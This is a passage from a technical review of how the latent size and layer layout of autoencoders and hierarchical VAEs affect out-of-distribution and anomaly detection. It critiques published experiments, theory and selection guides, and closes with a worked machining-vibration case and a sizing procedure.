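
On Fashion-MNIST, a top layer with a single dimension clearly hurt detection, and a ratio of 0.75 did best. But shrinking the layers steadily was not an advantage in itself, since four of the five controls beat the other three ratios. With KMNIST as the OOD data, the 8-16-8 control scored 0.987, almost the same as the best ratio's 0.988.

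On MNIST, the best ratio was 0.5, and all four ratios beat all five controls. However, the likelihood ratio isn't needed on MNIST. Havtorn and colleagues found that the plain ELBO of a model trained on MNIST already detected clothing with an AUROC of 1.000, so the sweep mainly shows how much a poor layout can damage the score.

For CIFAR-10, Williamson and colleagues chose 0.25 as the best ratio:

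| Layout | Ratio | Against SVHN | Against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202-20-2 | 0.1 | 0.310 ± 0.033 | 0.704 ± 0.017 |
| 170-43-11 | 0.25 | **0.880** ± 0.059 | **0.965** ± 0.013 |
| 128-64-32 | 0.5 | 0.873 ± 0.127 | 0.931 ± 0.014 |
| 97-73-54 | 0.75 | 0.846 ± 0.085 | 0.858 ± 0.048 |
| 56-112-56 | control | 0.574 ± 0.234 | 0.828 ± 0.106 |
| 70-77-77 | control | 0.682 ± 0.322 | 0.851 ± 0.107 |
| 56-80-98 | control | 0.263 ± 0.013 | 0.764 ± 0.048 |
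| 42-91-91 | control | 0.287 ± 0.021 | 0.733 ± 0.012 |
| 91-42-91 | control | 0.871 ± 0.014 | 0.823 ± 0.019 |

The results on faces support this choice, but the results on house numbers don't show which of the three larger ratios is best, because their averages differ by less than their standard deviations. The 91-42-91 control did about as well on house numbers and varied much less. The clearest result is that some layouts fail badly. The 202-20-2 layout, whose top layer has only two dimensions, and the 42-91-91 and 56-80-98 controls all ranked most house numbers as more normal than the photographs.

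### Easy OOD inputs

Layout made no difference on Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. Every model trained on Fashion-MNIST or MNIST detected these characters with an AUROC of 1.000. On notMNIST, every model trained on Fashion-MNIST reached at least 0.978. Williamson and colleagues suggest that detecting inputs so different from the training data takes only a little information, which even a badly divided latent space can hold.

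The layouts may have scored alike on Omniglot simply because its images are mostly white, which Havtorn and colleagues note makes them artificially easy to tell from clothing. When they inverted the brightness, their Fashion-MNIST model's AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.261 with the ELBO and from 1.000 to 0.954 with its best likelihood ratio. If Williamson and colleagues used the original white images, inverted ones might have revealed differences between the layouts.

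### Does mutual information explain the best ratio?

Williamson and colleagues explain their results through the information bottleneck, a principle for choosing a code Z that keeps information about a target Y and discards the rest of the input X. It minimises

I(X; Z) − βI(Z; Y)

where β sets the importance of the target. They use it to argue that each layer, like the model as a whole, can have too little capacity or too much.

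To test this, they estimated the mutual information between the image and the top code z₃. The mutual information was lowest at r = 0.1 on all three data sets and increased with r. On CIFAR-10 it rose steeply and the estimates became more variable, but detection was best at r = 0.25. More information in the top layer therefore did not always mean better detection.

Raising r enlarges the top layer and shrinks the lowest one at the same time, and either change could affect detection, so the estimates cannot establish the cause. On CIFAR-10, going from r = 0.1 to 0.75 increases the top layer from 2 dimensions to 54 and reduces the lowest from 202 to 97. The estimates are also approximate. The estimator replaces log p(x) with the ELBO, which is lower and so raises the estimate, and it samples the other layers from their priors, which tends to lower the estimate.

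Fashion-MNIST doesn't show the predicted decline. Its best ratio is 0.75, the largest tested, which contradicts the statement in the paper's appendix that the best ratio is never 0.75. The appendix also states that the best ratio never has the highest mutual information, which cannot be true for Fashion-MNIST if mutual information rises with r up to 0.75. The 10-11-11 control is some evidence of a peak, since its nearly equal layers correspond to a ratio of about 1 and its AUROC was lower, at 0.914. The best ratio could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

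### A bound on values, applied to dimensions

The argument against large layers also relies on a mathematical bound. Williamson and colleagues write that the error in estimating I(Z; Y) from n samples is at most of order

|Z||Y|/√n

and they interpret |Z| as the number of latent dimensions. They take the bound from Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, where the corresponding symbol means something else. It is the number of different values that a discrete code can take.

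The number of values a code can take grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, and is infinite for continuous codes. With ten levels in each dimension, a two-dimensional code can take 100 values and an eight-dimensional code can take 100 million. Even 100 values are too many for Shamir and colleagues' first theorem to give a useful bound on Fashion-MNIST. With 60,000 training images and 95% confidence, the theorem bounds the error in I(X; Z) at about 6.7 nats, but a code with 100 values can carry at most 4.6 nats.

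Another problem is that the theorem assumes a sample that represents both X and the target Y. In OOD detection, Y would indicate whether an input is normal or OOD, but the VAE's training set contains only normal images, so Y never varies. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect that a larger layer will harm OOD detection, although the experiments may still show that it does.

### What the existence proof establishes

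Williamson and colleagues also prove that a best ratio exists. They assume that a layer with l dimensions contributes f(l) to detection, where f is continuous and bounded above, and they add up the contributions:

F(r) = f(l₁) + f(l₂) + … + f(l_N)

A continuous function always reaches a maximum on an interval that includes both its ends. The proof applies this theorem to ratios above 0 and up to 1, but that interval leaves out 0, so the function F could keep rising as r approaches 0 without reaching a maximum.

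Adding r = 0 repairs the proof, because the proof also assumes that f approaches a fixed value as a layer shrinks to nothing. But the maximum could then be at r = 0, where all the dimensions are in one layer, or at r = 1, where the layers are equal, so the theorem doesn't show that an intermediate ratio is best. In practice, a best layout must exist, since there are only 465 ways to divide 32 dimensions among three layers with at least one dimension each.

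The assumption that every layer has the same f also fits the results poorly. If each extra dimension helps less than the one before, layers of equal size always give the largest sum. For example, if f(l) = √l, the sum is 9.48 for the 18-9-5 layout and 9.80 for an 11-11-10 layout. A smaller ratio can give a larger sum if dimensions are more useful in the lower layers, but the theory doesn't include that possibility. It can also do so if f has a more complicated shape, but the experiments did not measure f.

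### Was the total fixed?

The experiments compare ways of dividing a nominally fixed total of latent dimensions, so they can't show whether a larger latent space would improve detection. The paper gives a budget of 228 for CIFAR-10, but eight of the nine layouts add up to 224 and the 56-80-98 control adds up to 234.

The grid in the lowest layer matters far more. Williamson and colleagues state that they parameterised the latent variables exactly as in the original setup. If they kept Havtorn and colleagues' 14 by 14 grid, each dimension assigned to the lowest layer adds 196 latent values, while one assigned to a higher layer adds only one. The totals for the greyscale layouts would then be:

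| Layout | Latent values | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST (against MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| 28-3-1 | 5,492 | 0.715 |
| 24-6-2 | 4,712 | 0.858 |
| 18-9-5 | 3,542 | 0.880 |
| 14-10-8 | 2,762 | 0.948 |
| 8-16-8 | 1,592 | 0.917 |

Every layout would have more latent values than the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.75 would also halve the total number of latent values, so some of the improvement in detection could come from a smaller latent space that copies less fine detail. Total size can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-16-8 layout has fewer values than 14-10-8 and a lower AUROC.

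Changes elsewhere in the model can have larger effects than the choice between two reasonable layouts. Havtorn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.984 for the 8-16-8 layout on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, whereas Williamson and colleagues measured 0.917 for the same layout and 0.948 for their best one. They used a more flexible noise model for greyscale images, which may explain some of the gap.

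They also chose the best ratio for each data set by its average performance on the same OOD sets that they used to report results, so the results for those ratios are somewhat optimistic. The choice was fairly consistent, though. For Fashion-MNIST, the ratio that did best against KMNIST was also the best of the four against MNIST.

### Dividing information instead of dimensions

If a layer's size only loosely controls what it encodes, a designer could control the information directly. Xiao and Bamler (2023), in *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders*, split the KL term into one part per layer and give each part its own weight. For two layers, training minimises

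D + β₂R(z₂) + β₁R(z₁ | z₂)

Here D is the reconstruction loss, R(z₂) is the KL term of the top layer, and R(z₁ | z₂) is the KL term that the lower layer adds given z₂. Raising β₁ increases the penalty on information in the lower layer without changing the number of dimensions in either layer. Splitting the KL term this way requires an encoder that works from the top layer down, as the decoder does.

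In a model with two latent layers trained on images of house numbers, the best weights β₁ and β₂ depended on whether the goal was to reconstruct images, generate new ones or use the codes for other tasks such as classification. Equal weights were not best for any of the three. Xiao and Bamler did not test OOD detection, but their method would allow a better-controlled experiment than changing r. Varying β₁ and β₂ with the layout fixed would show whether detection depends on how much information each layer carries or on how many dimensions it has.

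## How can the latent size be chosen when the unfamiliar inputs are not known?

The best latent size depends on the OOD inputs, and the designer usually has none when choosing it. Across the seven medical data sets described earlier, the best size for reconstruction error ranged from 4 to 128. The designer can tell from normal data that a code is too small, but not that it is large enough to copy unfamiliar inputs. The designer therefore has to assume something about the OOD inputs, choose a size using examples that fit the assumption, and test it on examples of a different kind.

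### Why no size is best for every OOD source

Zhang and colleagues' theorem that no score beats chance on every OOD source holds even for a detector that knows the exact distribution of normal inputs. Shifting probability in that distribution between inputs with equal scores creates an OOD source with the same distribution of scores. At every threshold, the detector flags the same share of normal and OOD inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

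Suppose normal inputs are points in a plane whose two coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Their likelihood depends only on their distance from the centre. If we move each point to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ without changing that distance, the likelihoods have the same distribution as before, even though the points now all lie on one line. A score based on the angle would detect this change, but it would miss unfamiliar inputs from some other source.

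If two latent sizes rank normal inputs differently, neither can be better for every OOD source. Each score can be replaced by its rank among normal inputs, from 0 to 1. If an OOD source produces only inputs very similar to a normal input x, its AUROC is roughly the rank of x. The average rank of normal inputs is ½ at every latent size, so if a model with d = 16 gives some of them higher ranks than a model with d = 4 does, it must give others lower ranks. A source that produces only inputs like those others is easier to detect at d = 4.

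### Which assumptions are enough?

These examples use OOD inputs that could also occur as normal inputs. A designer might reasonably assume that the two never overlap, as Zhang and colleagues do for house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. Likelihood would then separate them perfectly if the model matched the normal distribution exactly. But a real model is trained on a finite set of examples, so it can only estimate where the normal region ends.

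Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that if half the test inputs are OOD, no method can keep its expected error below 25% for every non-overlapping pair of normal and OOD sources. Detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible normal input. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. To know in advance how many training examples are enough, the designer also needs a limit on how widely the normal data spread.

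Detection is also learnable without the minimum distance if the sources don't overlap and the density of either one changes no faster than a known rate.

Garov and Chaudhuri do not study latent size, but a detector that measures distance between codes works only if normal and OOD inputs remain separated after encoding. In the earlier linear example, an OOD input shifted only in the tenth direction has the same code as a normal input at any size below d = 10. Assuming a minimum distance between codes therefore assumes that the code keeps the relevant difference between the inputs.

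Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how hard it is to know which differences are relevant. They measured Mahalanobis distance in the features of four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They then applied PCA to normal and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever worked best for each OOD data set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

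With one classifier, the 32 components that improved detection of one OOD data set made detection significantly worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. The OOD data affected the components' directions as well as their number, so this result does not isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a code tuned to one kind of OOD input can be a poor choice for another.

### Choosing a size on the test anomalies

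Many studies try several sizes and highlight the one with the best test result. That result shows what the method could achieve if the designer already knew the right size, so it overstates what to expect when the designer doesn't. It is too high even when all the sizes are equally good, because AUROC varies between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.02 and eight equally good sizes are each trained once, the one with the highest AUROC will on average appear 0.028 better than it is.

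*Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) chose a latent size of six using only ordinary particle collisions, based on the PCA variances and the reconstruction loss. It compared sizes on simulated signals of new particles only afterwards, and the comparison supported the choice.

### Guides that use only normal data

A designer can use several guides without any real OOD inputs:

| Guide | What it measures | Models to train |
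|---|---|---|
| Held-out reconstruction error | How well a code represents new normal inputs | One per size |
| Explained variance | Share of variation that d linear directions capture | None |
| Intrinsic dimension | Number of directions in which the data vary locally | None |
| Active dimensions | Number of dimensions a VAE uses | One large VAE |
| Synthetic anomalies | Detection of artificial OOD inputs | One per size |
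| Averaging over sizes | Combined score of several models | One per size, all kept in use |

**Held-out reconstruction error** is good for detecting underfitting. If the error is still falling steeply at d = 8, a code of that size probably misses regular variation in the normal data. But the error usually keeps falling after detection has started to get worse, as it did for the conventional autoencoder in *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics*. Choosing the latent size with the lowest error would therefore favour codes that are too large.

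Held-out likelihood has a similar weakness. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with the correct mean, 0, has the best likelihood on normal data and an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's mean far below zero makes its likelihoods very low but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because larger inputs then always get lower likelihoods.

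**Explained variance** requires only one PCA of the training data. The designer keeps enough directions to reach a target such as 95% or 99% of the total variance. In the linear example, 95% requires three directions and 99% requires nine. With reconstruction error as the score, three directions work much better than nine for a shift in every direction, but much worse for a shift in the last direction alone. Choosing a target therefore involves an implicit assumption about the OOD inputs.

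PCA also overestimates the size needed when the data are curved. *Dimensionality Reduction and Anomaly Detection for CPPS Data using Autoencoder* (2020) describes a machine with six electric drives and three related measurements for each. The autoencoder brought the reconstruction error below 1% with a latent size of five to eight, whereas PCA needed 14 components. One reason is that electrical power depends on the square of the voltage, a relationship that no single straight line can represent.

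Convolutional autoencoders often arrange the code as a grid, so the designer must choose how many values, or channels, to store at each grid point. Guo (2026), in *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, adapts PCA to this case. The method cuts the training images into square patches, finds the variances λⱼ of the patches' principal directions, and chooses the smallest number of channels c for which

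(λ₍c₊₁₎ + λ₍c₊₂₎ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) ≤ δ

where δ is the share of variance that the reconstruction may lose. At δ = 0.01, the prediction matched the size that trained non-linear patch autoencoders needed on ten of 13 data sets, and it was one channel off on the other three. In a comparison on four data sets, all four chosen models met the error target. A search that trained 46 networks succeeded on only two.

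At looser targets, the rule increasingly overestimated how many channels non-linear networks needed. Guo's target is also reconstruction accuracy, so the method finds the smallest code that represents normal images to a given accuracy. It does not show whether that code will also represent a lesion or a scratch.

**Intrinsic dimension** can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring training examples. If Tⱼ(x) is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate used in *CaloMan* (2022) is

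d̂ = 1 / average of log(Tₖ(x)/Tⱼ(x))

where the average covers all n training examples and j = 1 to k − 1. In data with many dimensions, neighbours tend to lie at similar distances, so the ratios are close to 1 and the estimate is high. With k = 2, for example, an average log ratio of 0.25 gives an estimate of four dimensions.

*CaloMan* uses this estimate to set the latent size of a model of particle showers, because training many models would take a lot of computation. *Graph Regularized Autoencoder and its Application in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses another neighbour-based estimate for an anomaly detector, but notes that there is still no consensus on how to choose the size.

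The estimate depends on k, which sets the scale at which the method measures the data, and noise can raise the estimate when k is small. *Dimension Estimation Using Autoencoders* (Bahadur and Paffenroth, 2019) points out that compressing data below its estimated dimension is likely to lose information, so the estimate is most useful as a rough lower limit on the latent size. It need not be the best size for detection, since the peak at the intrinsic dimension in the top-quark experiment depended on the choice of anomaly.

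**Counting active dimensions** requires training one VAE with more latent dimensions than it is likely to need. If the VAE leaves most of them unused, raising d further will probably change little. The count is a poor guide to the best size for a plain autoencoder, which has no KL term. Lucas and colleagues found that the count also depends on training settings, such as the starting value of the decoder's noise.

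All four guides assume that the training data are clean. Diop and Plantevit found that making 5% of the training set anomalous lowered their detector's mean AUROC from 0.833 to 0.751 on seven small data sets, with the latent size held at 200. Contamination may also favour smaller codes, since a model with a large code can learn to represent the anomalies in its training data. *Novelty Detection via Robust Variational Autoencoding* (2020) reports results for latent sizes from 2 to 64 with a training outlier ratio of 0.3. Its VAE did best with two dimensions on both data sets, although the decline at larger sizes was clear on only one. None of these tests used clean training data, so they cannot show whether contamination is why the smallest size did best.

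### Synthetic anomalies

Another option is to create artificial anomalies from normal images and choose the model that detects them best. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (Fung, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of making these anomalies. One copies a piece of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. The other uses a diffusion model to blend two normal images, which can produce anomalies such as a realistic bird that belongs to no real species.

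They used these images to choose among ten pre-trained image classifiers. They scored each test image by the distance between its classifier features and those of the nearest normal images. The table gives the average AUROC on real anomalies. "Hardest" means the species or defect most difficult to detect. MVTec-AD and VisA contain photographs of industrial products.

| Real anomalies | Largest model | Chosen on blended images | Chosen on pasted images | Best model |
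|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all other species | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.991 |
| Birds, hardest species | 0.653 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.826 |
| MVTec-AD, hardest defect | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.785 |
| VisA, hardest defect | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.752 |

Both kinds of synthetic anomaly helped with the hardest bird species. On MVTec-AD, using either kind did worse than taking the largest model. Fung and colleagues attribute the weaker industrial results to small defects that the classifiers' features barely separate from normal products.

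Synthetic anomalies also need to be hard to detect. When Fung and colleagues used unrelated photographs from TinyImageNet instead, nearly every model detected them perfectly, so the results were of little use for choosing the best model.

Artificial spots may identify a good latent size if they resemble the real anomalies, but they may not if the real anomalies are diffuse. Hanaoka and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained with artificial blobs, although they did not vary latent size. Limiting the information in the code added little for brain tumours, which resemble the blobs, but raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.13 on chest X-rays (RSNA), retinal photographs and tissue images, where the abnormalities are diffuse or subtle. A designer who validated only on blobs might wrongly conclude that the limit was unnecessary.

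### Averaging over several sizes

A designer can also avoid choosing a single size by combining the scores of models with different latent sizes. The scores first need a common scale, such as each input's rank among held-out normal inputs. *Unsupervised Boosting-based Autoencoder Ensembles for Outlier Detection* (2019) describes an earlier method, RandNet, that takes the median score of many autoencoders with randomly removed connections. A designer could take the median across autoencoders with different latent sizes in the same way.

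This is worth trying because deep detectors can be very sensitive to their settings. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2022) reports that the performance of one type of autoencoder varied by a factor of up to 37 on several data sets. *MacrOData* (2026) found substantial variation with only five random configurations per detector. These comparisons changed many settings at once, so they do not show how much of the variation came from latent size.

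Averaging scores across latent sizes limits the harm from a very bad size, but it can also mask the sizes that work well. Suppose an ensemble has seven sizes and only the three smallest detect a certain anomaly. The median score would then fall in the normal range. Using the highest score would catch the anomaly, but if each model had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, about 30% of normal inputs would trigger at least one alarm. Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more anomalies.

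The ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and use. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) proposes stopping training at a better moment instead, which takes less computation. In some cases this made the results much less sensitive to other settings.

### A worked case: vibrations in metal cutting

*Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (Zeleny and Gawron, 2026) tested four latent sizes under four scoring rules. The data came from turning, in which a tool shapes a rotating piece of metal. The anomalies were periods of chatter, a strong vibration that can damage the surface. Zeleny and Gawron converted each 2.5-second recording into an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and trained the autoencoder on normal recordings only.

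Two scores average the absolute or squared error over the whole image. The other two divide the image into vertical strips, each covering a short period, and use either the largest strip error or the average of several large strip errors.

Precision is the share of flagged recordings that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous recordings that are flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. All three depend on the threshold, whereas PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds.

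| d | Score | Precision | Recall | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Absolute error | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.837 | 0.848 |
| 8 | Squared error | 0.613 | 0.703 | 0.645 | 0.849 |
| 8 | Worst strip | 0.785 | 0.641 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 8 | Several strips | 0.766 | 0.661 | 0.619 | 0.825 |
| 16 | Absolute error | 0.638 | 0.545 | 0.534 | 0.855 |
| 16 | Squared error | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.824 |
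| 16 | Worst strip | 0.509 | 0.496 | 0.487 | 0.745 |
| 16 | Several strips | 0.646 | 0.589 | 0.555 | 0.778 |
| 32 | Absolute error | 0.734 | 0.865 | 0.777 | 0.858 |
| 32 | Squared error | 0.658 | 0.939 | 0.753 | 0.860 |
| 32 | Worst strip | 0.721 | 0.660 | 0.637 | 0.798 |
| 32 | Several strips | 0.729 | 0.699 | 0.661 | 0.817 |
| 64 | Absolute error | 0.691 | 0.898 | 0.760 | 0.848 |
| 64 | Squared error | 0.659 | 0.925 | 0.748 | 0.849 |
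| 64 | Worst strip | 0.540 | 0.946 | 0.675 | 0.798 |
| 64 | Several strips | 0.600 | 0.951 | 0.720 | 0.832 |

With absolute error, PR-AUC ranges only from 0.848 to 0.858 across latent sizes, while F1 ranges from 0.534 to 0.837 on the same models. The models therefore rank recordings about equally well overall, and the difference in F1 probably comes mostly from how well the chosen threshold suited new recordings. Choosing by F1 alone would give d = 8 with absolute error, 32 with squared error and 64 with either strip score.

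Most of these differences are small compared with the spread in PR-AUC, which has a standard deviation of 0.118 to 0.149. Changing the latent size moves the average by at most 0.055 under any one score. Much of the spread may come from some machining runs being harder than others. In the final evaluation, the PR-AUC for absolute error ranged from 0.517 to 1.000 across five groups of runs, and the hardest groups were also difficult for other detectors. Comparing sizes within each group would remove much of this variation, but the published sweep gives only averages.

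Zeleny and Gawron ran the sweep while developing the model, to check whether performance depended strongly on size, so they kept it separate from their final evaluation. Reporting the best of its 16 combinations as final performance would have favored one that scored well by chance. In the final evaluation, they kept all recordings from the same machining run together, so that no run appeared in both training and testing.

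The final model uses d = 16, which had the lowest F1 in the sweep under every score. The paper reports that a moderate size gave the best balance in its wider tuning, but the tuning results do not support 16 in particular. The final model's PR-AUC with absolute error was 0.819 ± 0.230, compared with 0.882 ± 0.138 for isolation forest, an older method without a neural network.

The choice of score mattered much more on the main data set, from an industrial machine that cuts gear teeth. With the latent size d fixed at 16, the PR-AUC was 0.593 for squared error over the whole image and 0.979 for the worst of seven strips. The strips suited the short bursts of vibration on that machine but gave no consistent advantage on the turning data.

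### A procedure for choosing the size

The evidence supports the following steps:

1. **State the expected shifts.** List the kinds of OOD input that the detector should flag, such as small defects or new categories, and the changes it should ignore, such as a different camera.

2. **Fix the score.** Decide how to measure the error or distance and how to combine it over the input. Changing the score after seeing the results would add another choice that could fit the test data by luck.

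3. **Sweep sizes on a logarithmic grid.** Sizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 cover a wide range with eight settings, and five random seeds for each require 40 training runs. Everything else should stay the same, and no other layer should be narrower than the largest code.

4. **Choose on validation shifts.** Use real examples of some expected shifts if possible, and synthetic ones otherwise. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds, a difference of less than about 0.025 between two five-seed averages could easily be noise. Among sizes that close together, prefer the one that does best on its worst validation shift.

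5. **Test on different shifts.** New images of the same defect test only whether the choice works for that defect. A different defect or data source tests whether it transfers. Held-out normal inputs are enough to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, as Bomatter and colleagues note, but they can't show how many OOD inputs that threshold will miss.

6. **Report the whole curve with its spread.** Give the result for every size and every shift, including the sizes that did badly. An average over shifts could hide a size that works well for scratches and fails for stains.
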